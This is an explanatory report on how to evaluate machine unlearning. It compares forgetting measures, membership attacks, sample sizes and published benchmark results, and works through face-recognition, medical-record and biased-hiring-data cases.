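If the retrained model's score rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.4, the result is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The unlearned model recovered the information twice as fast, so the measure had probably missed information that remained in that model.

| Measure | Faithfulness | Robustness to quantization | Robustness to relearning |
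|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Min-K membership attack | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength came first overall. It measures how little of an answer the tester must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. The truth ratio was the most faithful measure but one of the least robust to relearning. The membership attack was also good at detecting knowledge, but its results often changed after quantization. These robustness scores depend partly on the unlearning methods, since a measure looks more reliable if the methods actually remove the information.

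*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* found a sharper disagreement between measures among 234 unlearned models that answer questions about images. Of the 170 models with at least 70% accuracy on the retained data, 132 had moved closer to the retrained model in forget and retain accuracy, but 159 had moved farther from it in their internal activations, so at least 121 did both. The success of a membership attack was not reliably related to closeness to the retrained model's accuracy.

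Some bad scores come from faulty experiments. The same study found that MMBench, a collection of image questions, has 4,377 entries but only 1,175 different questions. A random split therefore puts about half of the questions in the forget set into the retain set too, so the model keeps learning them. On another benchmark, MLLMU-Bench, the models had barely memorised the forget set, so there was little to unlearn.

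*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) used MLLMU to compare 13 measures and also found that they differed in faithfulness and robustness. A membership attack called Min-K%++ came last overall, as it had in Dorna and colleagues' study. The benchmark's training procedure may have produced stronger memorisation, so anyone using it should check this before interpreting the scores.

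## Choosing tests for single, mixed and conflicting purposes

Tests disagree about the same model so often that a company could usually find one that its model passes. It should therefore settle the following points before it sees any results:

1. **The harm.** The seller who closed her account doesn't want anyone to learn that the classifier trained on her photos.
2. **The observer.** Customers see only a label, a business partner may see probabilities, and anyone who downloads the model can read its parameters.
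3. **The reference.** This is the retrained model if the forget set is complete, or verified correct answers if faulty data may remain in the retain set.
4. **The target.** The reference gives the value to aim for, and the company decides how far from it is acceptable.
5. **The test.** It has to measure the harm with at least as much access as the observer has.
6. **The sign of failure.** The company writes down which result would make it reject the model.

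The choice of test often depends on how much access outsiders have to the model. If they see only its outputs, it may be enough to show low accuracy on the forget set, high accuracy on the retain set and a low success rate for membership inference attacks. Yong and colleagues warn that these results reveal little about what information the model's features still hold, which matters if anyone can download the model.

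| Purpose | Harm | Observer | Reference | Target | Main test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Someone learns that a person's data was in the training set | Anyone with the data and access to the model | Models that never trained on the data | Attack does no better than chance | U-LiRA or RULI on the most exposed examples | Confident, correct identification of even a few examples |
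| Class removal | The model still gives the withdrawn answer | Users who see labels | Model retrained without the class | Almost no predictions of the class | Old, new and unrelated images, plus accuracy for each remaining class | The class still appears, or a similar class gets worse |
| Labelling errors | Wrong answers on the affected inputs | Users | Model trained without any of the errors, or verified labels | Accuracy of that model | Corrected accuracy on new examples | One wrong answer replaces another |
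| Group bias | The model serves one group worse | The people affected | A minimum accuracy set for every group | Every group above the minimum | Worst-group accuracy and each gap in error rates | The gap shrinks only because the better-served group gets worse |

The same change in accuracy can mean different things in different rows. Goel and colleagues point out that removing correct but private data usually lowers accuracy somewhat, while removing faulty data should improve accuracy on the inputs it damaged. A small loss on bicycles could therefore be a normal result of the seller's request, but a loss on scooters after the company removes the mislabelled ones would mean the correction had failed.

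### An erasure request in a face recogniser

*Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) describes a face recogniser trained on 400 photos of each of 200 people, with one class per person. If one of these people asks for erasure, her 400 photos are both a private forget set and a whole class.

Privacy and class removal have the same target for the label, a forget error of 100%, as with any whole class. Since she asked for erasure, privacy takes priority and this output test is only a minimum. The company should also delete her name from the list of answers and run the tests for secret removals, including the class membership attack and U-LiRA.

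Many face recognition systems turn each photo into a list of numbers, known as an *embedding*, and report a match when two embeddings are similar enough, without using a list of people. *Damnatio Memoriae* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) points out that deleting someone's photos and retraining doesn't stop such a system from recognising that person, because it can match people it never trained on. In the paper's experiments, none of the people to be forgotten were in the training data. *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion* (2025) reports that existing approximate unlearning methods have limited success in breaking up the pattern that identifies a person in the embeddings.

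The two purposes conflict here. If the model matches her photos as well as it matches any stranger's, it meets the privacy criterion but can still track her from one camera to another. If the company changes the model so that it never matches her, she is harder to track, but anyone with two photos of her could notice that the system fails on her in particular.

When a person asks a company to remove her from a face recognition system, the choice of test should depend on what she asked for. If she withdrew her data, the unlearned model should be compared with one retrained without that data, and the company should also delete any photos and embeddings of her stored for comparison. If she wants the system to be unable to match her, two photos of her should score like photos of two unrelated people. Öztürk and colleagues test this with photos taken on separate occasions, at the similarity threshold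 the system would use in practice. Their best method worked whenever at least one of the two photos had been used for the forgetting, so a tester should also try pairs in which both photos are new.

### A withdrawn patient record with a wrong label

*REMEDI* (Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues, 2026) tests unlearning on a model that uses hospital records to predict which of ten common conditions a patient has. Deleting one record removes none of the ten conditions, and records of similar patients may stay in the retain set. *REMEDI* measures success by applying the usual privacy criterion to the model's losses.

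Suppose a patient withdraws his record, which wrongly says that he didn't have heart failure. Retraining without the record removes both his data and the influence of the wrong label. The retrained model would probably predict heart failure for him, so a prediction that differs from the recorded label is the right result both for privacy and for correcting the label.

The purposes conflict over how to repair the model. To correct the error, the hospital could change the label and train on the record again, or use the record to search for similar mistakes, but both would use data that the patient has withdrawn. His withdrawal should take priority. The hospital can correct other patients' labels as a separate task and measure accuracy after the correction on verified records that it is still allowed to use.

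The wrong label also makes the privacy test harder. Models tend to memorise wrong labels, so this record may be one of the most exposed. If the tester compares it with correctly labelled unseen records, the attack may detect the wrong label instead of evidence that the model was trained on the record. A per-example attack such as U-LiRA avoids this because it tests every model on the same record with the same label. This test requires the record, so the hospital has to run it before deleting its last copy.

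Good performance on a medical task is no substitute for a privacy test. In *Lethe*, Chen and Shu (2026) tested unlearning on medical models that several participants train together without pooling their data. In one experiment, the models had to outline growths in images of the gut, and one participant then withdrew. On a scale where 1 means perfect overlap with the correct outline, a model retrained without the withdrawn images scored 0.557 on them, and a method called FedRecovery scored 0.564. The original model had scored only slightly higher, at 0.570, so the outlines reveal very little about whether unlearning worked. However, a membership attack scored 0.770 against FedRecovery, where 0.5 would be ideal.

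### A biased source that contains personal data

Suppose an employer screens job applications with a model trained partly on a recruitment agency's files. The files contain names and career histories, and the agency's recruiters rated women lower than equally qualified men. Deleting the files would remove the personal data and, if the bias came only from this agency, the cause of the bias.

If other agencies had the same habit, a retrained model would meet the privacy criterion but still be biased. If this agency supplied most of the examples of women engineers, deleting its files could also make the model less accurate for women engineers.

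If the people in the files have a valid right to erasure, the employer can't keep their data to balance the groups. It should delete the files, check for leaks, and then look for other data to bring every group up to the required accuracy. If nobody has such a right or has asked for deletion, reducing bias takes priority, and correcting the ratings may work better than deleting the files.

Requests from a source like this may arrive together. Cianfarani and Cohen studied people who coordinate their requests or react to earlier versions of the model. In their image experiments, deletion requests chosen by how much each example contributed to accuracy did clearly more damage than random ones. The employer should therefore repeat its group tests after every large batch of deletions. It should also check whether the people who remain have become more exposed, because Cianfarani and Cohen cite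 work by Carlini and colleagues in which removing the most exposed examples made others more exposed. RULI can measure this in the same run as leakage about the forgotten examples.

### How much data a verdict needs

A test on too few examples can pass a bad model or reject a good one. The illustrative figures below assume independent examples and 95% confidence.

| Result | Examples | True rate could be |
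|---|---|---|
| Membership attack is right half the time | 200, half of them forgotten | 43–57% |
| Membership attack is right half the time | 2,400, half of them forgotten | 48–52% |
| Model never predicts "car seat" | 1,000 | up to 0.3% |
| Model never predicts "car seat" | 3,000 | up to 0.1% |
| Model recognises 4 of 10 blond men | 10 | 12–74% |

For a membership attack on n examples, the margin around 50% is about

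1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

which is 6.9 percentage points for 200 examples. To halve the margin, the tester needs four times as many examples. If the model never predicts the removed class in n independent images, the upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. A rate of 0.3% sounds negligible, but on a site that receives a million photos a month, it would mean 3,000 wrong labels.

The first limit applies to the seller's request. If the company uses half of her 200 photos to train the basic attack, it has 100 left to test, along with 100 unseen ones. Hayes and colleagues also tested the basic attack on 100 forgotten and 100 unseen images per model, but they averaged the results over 5,120 models. A company with a single model can't do that, so it could conclude very little from an attack accuracy of 55%.

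Measuring the true positive rate at a low false positive rate takes even more data. With 100 unseen photos, a false positive rate of 1% means one false positive. With 1,000, it means about ten, and chance could easily make it five or fifteen. For group bias, the size of the smallest group matters more than that of the whole test set. To measure a group's accuracy to within five percentage points, the tester may need almost 400 examples from that group.

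The examples also have to be independent. A thousand photos of the same 50 car seats are much weaker evidence than photos of a thousand different seats. Adding photos doesn't account for chance differences between training runs, so the company should repeat the unlearning several times if it can.

Even then, the results need a retrained model for comparison. In *Deep Unlearn*, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) retrained ten models on CIFAR-100 without the removed images and ran a basic attack on each. The attack labelled 10% of the removed images as forgotten all ten times, whereas random guessing would do so for about one image in a thousand. A simple attack apparently labels some images as forgotten whatever the model has done, so a company that found the same photo flagged in every run wouldn't have proof of a leak.

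### What large comparisons found

Instead of testing every method itself, a company might pick the winner of a published comparison. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025), in *MUBox*, compared 23 methods in six scenarios, with 11 measures. They used the settings that each method's original paper recommended. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when they removed 1,000 images of one class and when they removed all 5,000:

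| Model | Forget error, 1,000 images | Test accuracy | Forget error, whole class | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 6.6% | 93.03% | 100% | 84.15% |
| PGU | 8.2% | 91.48% | 14.9% | 90.67% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 92.85% | 100% | 83.58% |
| SSD | 100% | 82.37% | 100% | 83.81% |

PGU, a gradient-based method, came close to retraining when only part of the class had to be removed, but it failed to remove the whole class. SCRUB and SSD removed the whole class but did not come close to retraining when only part of it had to be removed. In that partial removal, SCRUB still labelled all 1,000 removed images correctly, although it had overshot badly in the experiment with the 100 dogs. SSD recognised none of the removed images, even though most of the class was still in the retain set.

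After whole-class removal, PGU had the highest test accuracy in the table, 90.67%, but this is a sign that the removal failed. The removed class made up a tenth of the test images, so a model that never predicts that class can't score above 90%.

The choice of attack can also change the conclusion. When Li and colleagues removed the 1,000 images with SalUn, an attack based on whether the model's answer was correct classified 0% of them as unseen, while one based on the model's confidence classified 99.3% as unseen. For the retrained model, the figures were 6.6% and 13.7%. The 99.3% looks like over-forgetting because it is so far above the retrained model's 13.7%, although Li and colleagues generally treat a higher figure as better.

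They also tested the removal of faulty data, with all the faults identified. FCS, which won the NeurIPS competition, was one of the best methods at correcting swapped labels. But when the fault was a planted trigger, images with the trigger still got the attacker's label 35% of the time after FCS, compared with about 10% after retraining. So a method that works on mislabelled photos may not work on poisoned ones.

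The older *Deep Unlearn* comparison tested 18 methods on five datasets and two kinds of network, always removing a random 10% of the training data. Cadet and colleagues ranked the methods by how closely they matched the retrained model's accuracy and by how well they resisted a basic membership attack. RNI, which repeatedly adds noise to the network, came seventh on accuracy and second on resistance. MSG, which resets the weights with the smallest gradients and then trains on the retain set, came first or joint first on both.

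Yet in each of the nine combinations of dataset and network, some other method beat MSG on one of these measures without doing worse on the other. MSG still ranked first overall because the ranking counted how often a method was in the leading group, and MSG was usually in that group without being the best in it. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, its test accuracy was 38%, compared with 55% for the retrained model and 54% for ordinary fine-tuning. A company with a similar task would have done better with fine-tuning.

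Some comparisons can't rank the methods because the task is too easy. Chen and Shu found that when one participant withdrew from a medical model, methods that kept the model useful were often almost indistinguishable. The differences became clear when they removed a whole class. A company can use published rankings to make a shortlist, but it should then test those methods on a practice removal of the same kind and difficulty as the real one.

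### Tuning for the criterion

*MUBox* and *Deep Unlearn* almost contradict each other about two methods, MSG and CT. CT swaps the rows and columns of the weights in the network's convolutional layers and then trains on the retain set. When *MUBox* removed 1,000 random images from CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 84.20% for MSG and 65.55% for CT, compared with 92.93% for the retrained model. *Deep Unlearn* recommends both methods as reliable. Some of its experiments also used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, but each experiment tried 300 combinations of settings for each method. The two papers' experiments differ in other ways, but the settings probably explain much of the disagreement.

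Cadet and colleagues chose the settings that minimised

⅓ · (retain gap + forget gap + validation gap) + attack advantage

Each gap is the difference in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models, and the attack advantage is zero when a membership attack does no better than guessing. These measures suit a privacy request but would be a poor choice for the scooters if the data team had found only some of the wrong labels. In that case, the company should tune for accuracy on photos with verified labels.

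The purpose has to be chosen before the method is tuned. If a company ran a privacy test on SCRUB without rewinding, the result would partly reflect that the method hadn't been tuned for privacy. A method can also do well just because its designers tuned it for the published test. Yoon and colleagues describe how this happens with language models. If the score counts how often a model fails to give the forgotten answer, methods that block answers have an advantage, and more reliable blocking comes to count as better unlearning.

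The practice forget set should also resemble the real one, which will usually contain both highly exposed and ordinary images. Naderloui and colleagues found that some well-tuned methods protected highly exposed images better than expected when the forget set contained only those images, and less well when it also contained ordinary ones.

Finally, the company needs separate data for tuning and for the final evaluation, because the best of 300 settings will look good partly by luck. *Learning with Unlearning* uses three separate sets: one to set the attack's threshold, one to choose the settings and one for the final evaluation.

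### Why one combined score can hide a failure

Many papers combine their results into an *average gap*. *Data Augmentation Improves Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines it as the average difference between the unlearned and retrained models in forget accuracy, retain accuracy, test accuracy and the result of a membership attack. A gap of zero means the two models match on all four. But two of the four, retain and test accuracy, measure how useful the model remains, and a model that has forgotten nothing does very well on both.

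The *MUBox* results for the 1,000 images of one class show that a small average gap doesn't mean a model has unlearned anything. Before any unlearning, the original model differed from the retrained one by 0.2 points in test accuracy, 0 in retain accuracy, 6.6 in forget accuracy and 13.1 on the confidence-based attack. Its average gap was therefore 5.0 points, close to SCRUB's 4.7, although it still held everything that the company wanted to remove.

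*LoTUS* (2025) reports the best average gap for its own method, although the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set was higher than the retrained model's. The paper argues that this isn't poor unlearning, because the method keeps the model useful even for forgotten examples, and a more sensitive comparison of the models' outputs gave a good result. The higher accuracy may be acceptable when the goal is usefulness, but it needs a closer look for a privacy request, because the extra accuracy may come from the examples that the person asked to remove.

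Multiplying test results gives a single bad result more weight than averaging them does. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* subtracts each of four accuracy gaps from 1 and multiplies the resulting scores. If three gaps are zero and the fourth is 80 points, the product is 0.2, while the average score is 0.8. But a product still misses whatever the individual tests don't measure. When the same paper compared the models' features instead of their answers, the ranking of the methods changed, and every unlearned model was more similar to the original model than to the retrained one.

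It is safer to set a separate limit for each measure that matters and reject any model that misses one. In *MUBox*, a method called L-CODEC had a perfect forget error of 100% after whole-class removal but a test accuracy of 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. A minimum test accuracy would have ruled it out. The company can then choose among the models that pass by cost, or by whichever measure matters most for the request.
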